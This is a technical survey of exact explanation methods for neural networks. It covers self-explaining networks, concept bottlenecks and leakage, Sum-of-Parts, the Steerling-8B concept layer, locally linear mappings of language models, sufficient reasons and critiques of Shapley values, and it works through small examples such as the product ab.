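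If the coefficients were constants, raising concept $i$ by one unit would raise the sum by $\theta_i$. The chain rule turns this into a statement about the input gradient, which would equal $\theta^T J_h$, where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of each concept with respect to each feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^T J_h(x)\big\|.$$

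When the concepts are the raw features, $J_h$ is the identity matrix, so the penalty compares the coefficients directly with the input gradient. For a model that adds its contributions, the product rule gives the difference as $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x)$, the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the coefficients.

For example, a self-explaining network could compute the product $f(a, b) = ab$ with the coefficients $b/2$ for $a$ and $a/2$ for $b$. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ each coefficient is 0.25, each contribution is 0.125, and the sum is exactly 0.25. But the input gradient is 0.5 in both directions, so the penalty is about 0.35. No other coefficients give a lower penalty at this input, because they have to add up to 0.5 to give the right output, while the two derivatives add up to 1. Unless the model also has an offset that varies with the input, it can only reduce the penalty by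 computing something other than $ab$.

The full training loss is

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi \cdot \text{reconstruction error},$$

where the constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set how much the last two terms count. The reconstruction error applies when the network learns its own concepts, and measures how far a decoder falls short of rebuilding the input from the concepts alone. This stops the concepts from discarding most of the input. A further pressure towards sparsity keeps them from overlapping, and people find out what a concept means by looking at the training examples that activate it most.

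So the penalty encourages the model to behave like a linear one near each input but doesn't guarantee it, because training weighs the penalty against accuracy and applies it only at the training inputs. A small penalty at one point also doesn't show how far the nearly linear region extends. And because the penalty depends on a sum over concepts, it can stay small while two coefficients vary, if their changes cancel in the sum.

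On small tasks the loss of accuracy was modest. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network reached 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, though that is still nearly 50% more errors. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. This shows that variable coefficients help, but a comparison with an ordinary neural network would have been a better test of whether the explanation reduces accuracy.

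Setting $\theta_i$ to zero removes a term from the sum. This changes the output by exactly that term's contribution, with no need to choose a replacement value for a missing feature. Removing a term differs from changing the input, though. In the example above, removing the term for $a$ lowers the output by 0.125, while setting $a$ to 0 lowers it by 0.25, because $a$ also appears in the coefficient of $b$.

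### One feature at a time, aligned weights, or named concepts

Other designs put the restriction in the architecture instead of the loss. The strictest is the neural additive model, which Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, write as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} g_i(x_i) + \phi_0.$$

Each $g_i$ is a small network that receives a single feature, so a given age always makes the same contribution, whatever the rest of the patient's record contains. One can draw each $g_i$ as a curve, and the curves together are the whole model. The pneumonia model with the misleading asthma term belongs to the same family.

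However, a model with only single-feature terms can't represent interactions. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the best additive approximation to $ab$ is 0 for every input, for the same reason that the average causal effects cancel. Designers can add terms $g_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of features. One such term computes $ab$ exactly, but the explanation then attributes the output to the pair without dividing it between $a$ and $b$. The 46 features of the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, so these models also need a way to select only a few. Ji and colleagues also describe SASANet, a self-explaining network that learns terms equal to the Shapley values of its own output.

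B-cos networks can have many layers and still yield an exact sum. Each unit has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and returns

$$\|x\|\,|\cos(x, w)|^{B}\,\text{sgn}(\cos(x, w)),$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the unit's input and its weights. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B = 2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of its length instead of half, so only well-aligned inputs produce a strong response. The same output equals the input multiplied by the weights $|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} w$. Every layer therefore acts as a matrix that depends on its input, and multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one coefficient per pixel.

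Training can produce strong responses only by aligning the weights with common patterns in the data, so the coefficients tend to resemble those patterns. They reproduce the output exactly for the given image, but each coefficient depends on every pixel, and the design does not ensure that it equals the slope of the output.

A concept bottleneck limits the information that reaches the last step. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that each training picture is labelled with both a class, such as a species of bird, and concepts, such as black wings. One network predicts the concepts, and a second predicts the class from the concept scores. If the second is linear, each class's logit is a sum of contributions from named concepts. Users can also correct the predicted concepts. For example, a radiologist who sees a bone spur that the first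 network missed can set that concept to "present", and the prediction changes accordingly.

### Groups of features

For images and text, most features mean little alone, and You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, argue that a self-explaining model should add up the contributions of groups. Their proof concerns how well a fixed set of contributions accounts for what happens when only some features are present. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $x_S$ the input with every feature outside the set $S$ replaced by zero, and $\alpha_i$ the contribution of group $G_i$. The insertion error for $S$ is

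$$\Big| f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Big|.$$

For $ab$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, $f^*(x_S)$ is 0 with either feature alone and 0.25 with both. If $a$ and $b$ have separate contributions, the errors over the possible sets add up to

$$|\alpha_a| + |\alpha_b| + |0.25 - \alpha_a - \alpha_b|,$$

which can never be less than 0.25. Any credit given to $a$ or $b$ alone is wrong when the other is missing, and any credit withheld is missing when both are there. A single group containing both features, with a contribution of 0.25, has no error at all.

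You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for sums of two products that share a third of the features. They write the smallest possible total error as a linear program and use its dual to bound that error from below. They also prove that $m$ groups are always enough to bring the error to zero for a polynomial with $m$ terms.

Their conclusion that models with one contribution per feature can't represent even simple polynomials goes beyond the theorem. Additive models can't represent $ab$, but a model whose coefficients depend on the whole input can compute it exactly, for example with coefficient $b/2$ on $a$ and $a/2$ on $b$. The theorem bounds how well the contributions carry over to inputs with missing features, not how accurate the model is on complete inputs.

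You et al. also report that the lower bound grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of sets. In the two-product example with twelve features all equal to 1, contributions of zero would give a total error of 32, or less than 0.01 per set on average across the 4,096 sets.

Sum-of-Parts turns an existing network into a model that sums predictions from groups of input features. For each input, an attention layer picks up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features. The original network, with its weights frozen, makes a prediction from each group separately. A second attention layer gives each group a weight, often zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

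On ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for BagNet and 53.7% for FRESH, two earlier self-explaining designs. Keeping only the 20% of each image with the highest Shapley scores gave an error rate of 30.6%. The original network, which used the whole image, had an error rate of 9.7%, so Sum-of-Parts made almost three times as many mistakes. On a reading-comprehension task, Sum-of-Parts raised the error rate only from 31.8% to 36.6%.

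A model like this could encode the answer in the shape of its groups. The first attention layer would then determine the prediction, and the stated contributions would not explain it. You and colleagues tested for this by training a separate network to guess the class from the groups' outlines, without the pixels inside. It did no better than chance, whereas it guessed 13.4% of the classes correctly from the outlines produced by one of the gradient-based methods. This rules out the simplest way the stated contributions could be misleading. The sum still shows only which groups the frozen network used and how much each counted, not how the network got from a group's pixels to its prediction.

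### Steerling-8B: a concept layer in a language model

Guide Labs described Steerling-8B in August 2026. It has eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. Its last step resembles that of other language models. The network summarises the context in a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state $s$, and multiplies it by a vector $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get that token's logit. Just before this step, Steerling-8B has a layer that splits the hidden state into three parts:

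$$s = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum runs over 33,732 named concepts. Each has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum runs over 101,196 further concepts that have no labels in training, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual, whatever the two sums leave over. Since the last step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

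where $\phi_c(y) = k_c K_c^T W_y$ is the contribution of named concept $c$, with the same formula for unnamed ones, and $\rho(y) = \varepsilon^T W_y$ is the contribution of the residual. In the finished model at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time, so a reader has at most 160 contributions to look at.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form phrases, and software grouped the phrases and merged duplicates. The resulting concepts range from broad topics to narrow ones and include styles such as sarcasm. Another model then labelled the training text, more than a trillion tokens, passage by passage. Each label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not which tokens express it, so during training, a concept counts as detected if it is active at any token in the passage.

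Training the layer adds three terms to the loss. The first makes the activations match the labels, the second trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and the third penalises correlation between named and unnamed concepts. Training also randomly deletes parts of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it.

#### Cost and scaling

The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Its size grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows with the square of that length. Madsen and colleagues expect the layer's share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

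To find out whether the layer makes models worse, they trained two kinds of language model with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. Adding the layer slightly changed how fast the prediction loss falls as compute grows, and they conclude that the harm to performance doesn't increase with scale. The measurements support this for the range tested but are weak evidence beyond it, because the concept layer takes up most of the smallest models' parameters. This makes those models perform worse, so the improvement with scale looks steeper than it is.

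For models that write from left to right, the fitted loss at unlimited compute is lower with the layer (1.19, 90% interval 0.49 to 1.59) than without it (1.86, 90% interval 1.52 to 1.93). The intervals overlap, so the fits don't show which version would have the lower loss in the long run. The fits predicted the loss of Steerling-8B fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72.

Their measures of interpretability also improved with compute. In the larger models, concepts account for more of the output, and a concept's vector points more clearly towards words that fit its name. A language model judge rated this fit at 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B before instruction tuning, close to the predicted 3.87.

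Madsen and colleagues then compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which date from 2023 to early 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent, and its two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
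| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B is 11% below its peers' average, which fits the headline claim that the model comes within about 10%. The instruction-tuned version, the kind most people use, is 26% below. Some of the gap surely comes from Steerling-8B's smaller amount of compute, and the peers also differ in data and design, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

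#### How much the residual carries

The equation for the logit is exact because the model defines the residual $\varepsilon$ as the hidden state minus the concepts, so adding them back together gives the hidden state whatever the concepts are. One could attach thousands of random vectors to any language model, call them concepts, and get an equally exact equation. The equation's value as an explanation depends on how much of the output passes through the concepts and whether their names are accurate.

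Madsen and colleagues measure the first as

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|},$$

where each entry is that part's total contribution to a logit. The average share was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after a second phase and 0.893 after instruction tuning, which leaves about 11% for the residual. The figure lumps named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't mean that concepts with human-readable labels account for 89% of the output.

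Taking absolute values also ignores cancellation between contributions, so the concept share can understate the residual's effect. Suppose the named concepts contribute 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1. The concept share is 0.9, but the residual supplies half of the final value, 2.

A small residual can also change which token scores highest. Suppose the concepts contribute 9.0 to one token's score and 8.8 to another's, while the residual adds 0.5 and 1.0. The second token then scores higher, 9.8 to 9.5, even though the first scores higher on the concepts alone.

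An experiment on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, indicates that the residual matters. Removing it makes the concept share 1 by definition, but the prediction loss was much worse throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual for this reason. The experiment shows only that this model couldn't adequately express the residual in concepts, not what the residual contains.

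### The network behind the terms

In all of these designs except the additive model, the sum begins late in the computation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of their network's capacity into computing the coefficients $\theta(x)$. Their explanation may show that a concept counted heavily for an image, but it is as hard to explain why that concept's coefficient was so large as it is to explain anything else a deep network computes.

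In one example, a self-explaining model classified a picture of a deer as a ship, and the contributions suggest that the blue background caused the error. This explanation is useful, but it relies on a concept that people had to interpret by looking at example images. The learned concepts in that experiment mostly captured colours and simple patterns such as stripes.

The same applies to Steerling-8B, where 32 layers of an ordinary transformer produce the activations. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable. To find out which words of a prompt mattered, they still use integrated gradients, with the mask token used in training as the baseline.

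The concept vectors give some control over the text. Late in the main training run, adding a concept's vector to the hidden states put the concept into the output more strongly (1.07 out of 2, as scored by a language-model judge) than asking for it in the prompt (0.91). But the text was of much lower quality (0.97 against 1.59), and some of the rarer concepts never became active, however large the added vector was. An exact account of the last step was not enough to make the concepts reliable controls, so Guide Labs had to train the model specifically to respond to such changes, which improved both scores.

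### Concepts that carry more than their names

A clearly named contribution can still mislead if its activation carries information beyond the named concept. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell crows from ravens using only the concept "black wings", which is true of both. The concept labels can't distinguish the birds, but if the first network returns 0.92 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, the second network can separate them perfectly. The explanation will be "black wings" in both cases.

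Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage using mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Here $C_i$ is the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's version of it, and $Y$ is the class. The class leaks into the concept if $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. Another concept, with true label $C_j$, leaks into it if $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. In the example, mutual information with the class is positive for the score and zero for the label.

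Madsen and colleagues describe a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the logit would be numerically correct, and changing the variable would have the predicted effect. But the reader would draw the wrong conclusion about what the model used.

Several tests use a model's accuracy to check for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far that accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor working from the true concepts, since any excess must come from other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures accuracy with shuffled concepts, which should fall to chance if the predictions depend on what the concepts mean. Label-free bottlenecks, which use no human concept labels, leaked strongly on these tests because their last step could recover the class from the exact activation values.

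A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores four designs by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than the true concepts do. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and the worst design scored 0.108. The best design scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image without using its concepts.

One remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the last step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way of limiting the information that reaches that step. In the example, rounding would make crows and ravens indistinguishable again.

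Another way to prevent leakage is to train the model's last step on the true labels, so that it never learns to exploit hidden detail in the activations. Guide Labs replaced the named activations with their labels at every training step at first, and at half the steps later on. In the second phase it phased the labels out, because they aren't available when people use the model. Leakage remains possible because the activations are continuous, and none of the four interpretability measures tests for it directly. They cover whether the model detects the right concepts, whether named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of the output passes through both, and whether a concept's vector favours words that fit the concept. After instruction tuning, the overlap measure rose from 1.55 to 2.86, its worst value in the three versions.

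Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always a defect. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either get the information some other way or make mistakes. In tests on photographs of birds, the bottlenecks that limited leakage lost the most accuracy when concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to judge models by whether correcting their concepts improves their predictions. Leakage would be benign in a model that passes this test. The proposal also includes training models to predict well when a user has set every concept by hand.

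Responding properly to corrections is a sensible standard for a radiologist who corrects a missed bone spur, but a poor one for an auditor who wants to know whether a model that screens loan applications uses gender. The model could respond properly to every correction and still encode gender in a concept called "employment history". Unnamed concepts and a residual at least mark the missing information as unidentified, provided that training really moves it there and out of the named concepts.

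## Does an exact explanation have to be a correct one?

The contributions in Steerling-8B add up exactly but can still mislead, because only the addition is exact. Researchers use the word "exact" for at least five properties of an explanation, and having one doesn't imply having another. For $ab$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$ they are:

| What is exact | For the product | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A derivative, computed without approximation | 0.5 for each feature | What happens after a larger change |
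| A sum of scores that equals the output minus the baseline output | 0.125 + 0.125, but also 0.25 + 0 | How to divide the output |
| A defined quantity, evaluated in full instead of sampled | The Shapley value, averaged over both orders | Whether the definition fits the question |
| An expression identical to the model's computation | $\tfrac{b}{2} \cdot a + \tfrac{a}{2} \cdot b$ | Whether the coefficients mean anything on their own |
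| A logical guarantee | With $a$ and $b$ both fixed, the output stays positive | How much each feature matters |

### Evaluating a quantity in full

Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so KernelSHAP usually samples them, and two runs can give different Shapley values. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees, avoids sampling by working through the branches of each tree. One version weights each branch by the number of training examples that followed it, so its result can differ from an average over the background distribution.

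With integrated gradients, the error depends on the number of steps in the numerical integration. If the sum for $ab$ uses the derivative at the end of each of $m$ steps, the score of $a$ is $0.125\,(1 + 1/m)$, which is 0.131 with 20 steps and 0.1254 with 300.

For Shapley values, the gap can be much larger. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on classifiers simple enough to compute them. The scores essentially never matched, and even the order of the features almost never did. Approximation error may not explain all of the mismatch, because the exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, while SHAP fills in missing features from a sample the user supplies.

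### Many exact sums for one product

Suppose we write a model as $f(x) = \theta(x) \cdot x$, with coefficients that may depend on the input. The product allows at least these:

| Coefficients $\theta$ | Contributions of $a$ and $b$ at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| $(b, 0)$ | 0.25 and 0 |
| $(0, a)$ | 0 and 0.25 |
| $(b/2, a/2)$ | 0.125 and 0.125 |

Each is correct for every $a$ and $b$, not just at this input. There are infinitely many more, because adding any multiple of $(b, -a)$ to the coefficients adds $ba - ab = 0$ to the sum. The contributions could even be 100 and −99.75. With $n$ features, exactness gives only one equation for $n$ unknown coefficients, so for a picture of 784 pixels, 783 of them are free.

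A self-explaining model computes its output from a particular set of coefficients, so its contributions are facts about its computation. But another model could return the same outputs from different contributions, and we can't tell from the outputs alone which set to prefer.

### Coefficients that are also slopes

An obvious way to narrow the choice is to require that each coefficient also be the slope, $\theta = \nabla f$. The contributions would then add up to the output and the coefficients would give the effect of tiny changes. Few functions allow this. Assume that $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$ for every $x$. Take one input, multiply it by a positive number $t$, and let $g(t) = f(tx)$. The chain rule, followed by the assumption applied at the point $tx$, gives

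$$g'(t) = \nabla f(tx) \cdot x = \frac{1}{t}\, \nabla f(tx) \cdot (tx) = \frac{g(t)}{t}.$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[\frac{g(t)}{t}\right] = \frac{g'(t)}{t} - \frac{g(t)}{t^2} = 0.$$

So $g(t)/t$ is constant, and its value at $t = 1$ is $f(x)$. Therefore $f(tx) = t f(x)$, which means the output must scale in proportion to the input. Differentiating this equation at $t = 1$ proves the converse.

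The product $ab$ doesn't meet this condition, because doubling both features quadruples it. A self-explaining network that computes $ab$ without an offset therefore can't bring its penalty to zero. ReLU networks meet the condition if they have no biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). For positive $t$, $\text{ReLU}(tz) = t\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so scaling the input by $t$ scales every layer's output by $t$. In such a network the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, so gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give identical scores.

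Even when a function scales in proportion to its input, scores based on its slopes aren't the only defensible ones. For example, Shapley values divide the output of $\min(a, b)$ differently.

### Giving the biases a share

Most networks have biases, and a ReLU network with biases computes $w \cdot x + c$ in each region where it is linear. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that because of the constant $c$, no attribution method can meet two requirements for every piecewise-linear function. The first is that the attribution map depends only on $w$ and $c$ in each region, so that every input in the region gets the same map, as it does with the gradient. The second is that the map and the input together determine the output.

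The proof is that a linear piece with $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters but the map has only $D$ entries, so two different pieces must share a map, which then can't determine both outputs. This also requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, one score could encode two numbers in its digits. The conflict is even clearer for completeness in the usual sense, because a map that is constant across a region has a constant sum there, while the output changes from point to point.

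As an example of the trouble, Srinivas and Fleuret take a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients give 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. The slopes are 3 and 1 at both points, so they find the change of ranking counter-intuitive. I­t looks less strange once we notice that

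$$\big[x_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\big] + \big[3x_2 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)\big]$$

equals their function in both regions. This is a plain sum of one term per feature, and at $(1.5, 1.5)$ the terms are 2.5 and 3.5. For someone who wants to account for the output, those are the natural scores.

Their remedy is to give the biases scores as well:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

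The proof treats each bias as the weight of an additional input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the result for such networks applies. In the saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, both 1s are biases. At $x = 0.5$, the feature contributes 0.5, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias −1, for a total of 0.5. The method needs no baseline, but at $x = 2$ it again attributes 0 to $x$ and assigns the whole output to the outer bias, which is the same for every input.

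With other activation functions, Srinivas and Fleuret count the difference between the output and the sum of gradient × input as an implicit bias. For $ab$ this gives $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25$, which is exact by definition, like the residual in Steerling-8B. Their saliency map for image networks, FullGrad, takes the absolute values of gradient × input and of the bias terms, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up, so the map no longer sums to the output.

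### A network as a collection of linear classifiers

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard, under which an explanation is exact if it is mathematically equivalent to the network. Their method, OpenBox, records which ReLUs are active for an input. With that pattern fixed, an active ReLU passes its input on and an inactive one returns 0, so everything before the softmax collapses into one matrix and one offset:

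$$F(x) = \text{softmax}(\hat{W}x + \hat{b}).$$

Whether a neuron is active depends on a linear inequality in $x$. Inputs with the same activation pattern therefore fill a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and the network is a set of linear classifiers, one for each polytope.

Chu and colleagues counted 78 patterns, out of a possible 1,024, in a network with ten hidden neurons that told ankle boots from bags. In a network with 22 hidden neurons, they counted 266 out of about four million. Both networks are tiny. In a large one, nearly every input may have its own polytope, and there would then be about as many classifiers as inputs.

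The weights OpenBox reports for a class are a row of $\hat{W}$, which is the input gradient of that class's logit. They therefore share the gradient's weaknesses, and adding the same function to every logit still changes them. In addition to the gradient, OpenBox reports the offset and the boundaries at which the weights stop applying.

Exact weights can also be hard to read. Chu and colleagues found that pictures of the weights looked cluttered for a network that distinguished coats from pullovers. They trained a second network under constraints that favour few and non-negative weights, and test accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.8% to 86.7%. The pictures of its weights were clearer, but they explain the second network rather than the first.

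### One set of matrices for one prompt

Language models contain operations that aren't piecewise linear, so they have no such polytopes. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found an exact rewriting for a single prompt. The idea is to write each operation as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input, and to freeze $A(x)$ at its value for that prompt:

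- Normalisation divides a vector by the square root of its variance. Golden freezes the divisor.
- Activation functions such as $\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$ multiply $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1. Golden freezes the factor.
- In attention, Golden freezes the proportions in which the softmax mixes the tokens.

If its linear layers have no biases, as in many open models, the frozen model contains only linear operations. Its derivative is one matrix $J_i$ per token, and $\sum_i J_i x_i$ reproduces the vector from which the model computes its logits. On Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the relative error was near $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. Golden's later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit. The error shrinks as precision increases, so it is rounding error, and the identity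 is exact. The ordinary derivative, with nothing frozen, doesn't reproduce the output.

A single Swish unit shows why the matrices hold only for that prompt. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, so the frozen expression is $0.88x$, which correctly gives 1.76. At $x = 1$ the frozen expression gives 0.88, but Swish gives 0.73. The slope is wrong even at $x = 2$, where the frozen expression has a slope of 0.88 and Swish has a slope of 1.09. A different prompt changes the divisors, factors and proportions throughout the model, so Golden has to compute new matrices, which takes about ten seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B. Golden first described the models as "locally linear" and later as "pointwise linear", which is more accurate.

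The coefficients also depend on which quantities we freeze. In the product $ab$, freezing $b$ gives the coefficients $(b, 0)$ and freezing $a$ gives $(0, a)$. Llama's activation layer multiplies two quantities that it computes from the same input, $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ and $Zx$. Golden freezes the first. Freezing the second, along with the sigmoid inside the first, would give different matrices and an equally small error. For any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^T/\|x\|^2$ also turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, and we can write it down without knowing anything else about the model. The tiny error therefore confirms Golden's algebra but is no evidence that the matrices describe how the model reached its output.

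As further evidence, Golden applied the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer to a new prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and Qwen 3 8B continued it with the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a pilot with one example for each of three models. The trivial matrix would also push new text towards the old output, so the experiment doesn't favour the frozen matrices over the trivial one.

### Sufficient reasons

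A sufficient reason is a set of features that, while held fixed, logically guarantees that the prediction can't change. For example, if the prediction is the sign of $ab$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, holding $a$ at 0.5 isn't sufficient, because $b$ can still turn negative and flip the sign. Holding only $b$ fails for the same reason, so the sufficient reason must include both. Because this method doesn't score each feature, it avoids having to divide credit between them, but it also doesn't show how much each one contributes.

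Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions by what the other features may do:

- Baseline: they take fixed reference values.
- Probabilistic: they vary at random, and the prediction must survive with at least a stated probability.
- Robust: they take any values within a stated distance of the actual ones.

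The robust version gives a guarantee for a whole range of inputs, but which sets are sufficient depends on how far the features can move. If $a$ and $b$ can move by at most 0.25, the product can't turn negative, so the empty set is sufficient. In the baseline version, fixing another feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. With the baseline $(-0.2, -0.2)$, the empty set is sufficient because the product is 0.04, but fixing $a$ alone is not, because $0.5 \times (-0.2)$ is negative.

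Finding a smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the baseline version is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, $n$. The robust and probabilistic versions are harder still, under standard assumptions. In the robust version, even checking one set is hard, since it means ruling out every counterexample. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. For the baseline and probabilistic versions, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon > 0$. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of $n$. Heuristics can still be fast on particular networks, but the sets they find may be larger than necessary.

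The alternative that Bassan and colleagues propose is to train networks to output sufficient reasons along with their predictions. A second output gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features above a threshold form the set. The network then runs again with the other features replaced, and training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{disagreement between the two runs} + \xi \cdot \text{size of the set}.$$

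Without the last term, the network could always select all the features, which are trivially sufficient. For the robust version, an attack algorithm searches for replacement values that change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues report small sets, found much faster than by searching after training, at comparable accuracy. But a failed attack does not prove that no such values exist, so these networks lack the guarantee that made sufficient reasons attractive. Which features are in the set could also encode the class, as with the groups in Sum-of-Parts.

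### Exact Shapley values against sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They noticed that exact Shapley values don't reflect this distinction.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. Their function returns 1 if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ the output is 0, and changing $x_1$ doesn't change it as long as the other three features are 0. Those three form the only minimal sufficient reason for the output, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet the exact Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.172, while each of the others gets −0.120.

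This happens even though the Shapley value is computed exactly. The Shapley value counts the effect of fixing $x_1$ at 0 while the other features are unknown, which doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs.

| Conflict | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 inputs |
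|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2 |

They emphasise the percentages of functions, which make the problem look more common than a user would find it, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is bad. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the existence proof to Boolean functions with any number of variables. Trained models aren't random truth tables, so we can't infer from these results how often the conflict arises in practice.

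Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the use of Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". It would be fairer to say that their examples refute a common reading of Shapley values, in which a large score means that changing the feature could change this prediction. The dummy axiom doesn't require a score of zero for $x_1$, because the function does depend on it. Relevance also has a limitation, since a feature can count as relevant because of one extremely rare combination of the other features' values.

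The same group later changed its diagnosis. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function $v(S)$, which is the average output when the features in $S$ are fixed, and not Shapley's formula. Their example returns −0.5 at $(0, 0)$, 1.5 at $(0, 1)$, and 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. At $(1, 1)$ only a change in $x_1$ can alter the output, but the exact scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$. Fixing $x_1$ first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, fixing it second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, and the two effects cancel. (They treat outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same, which strictly would make $x_2$ relevant too. Any smaller tolerance repairs the example.)

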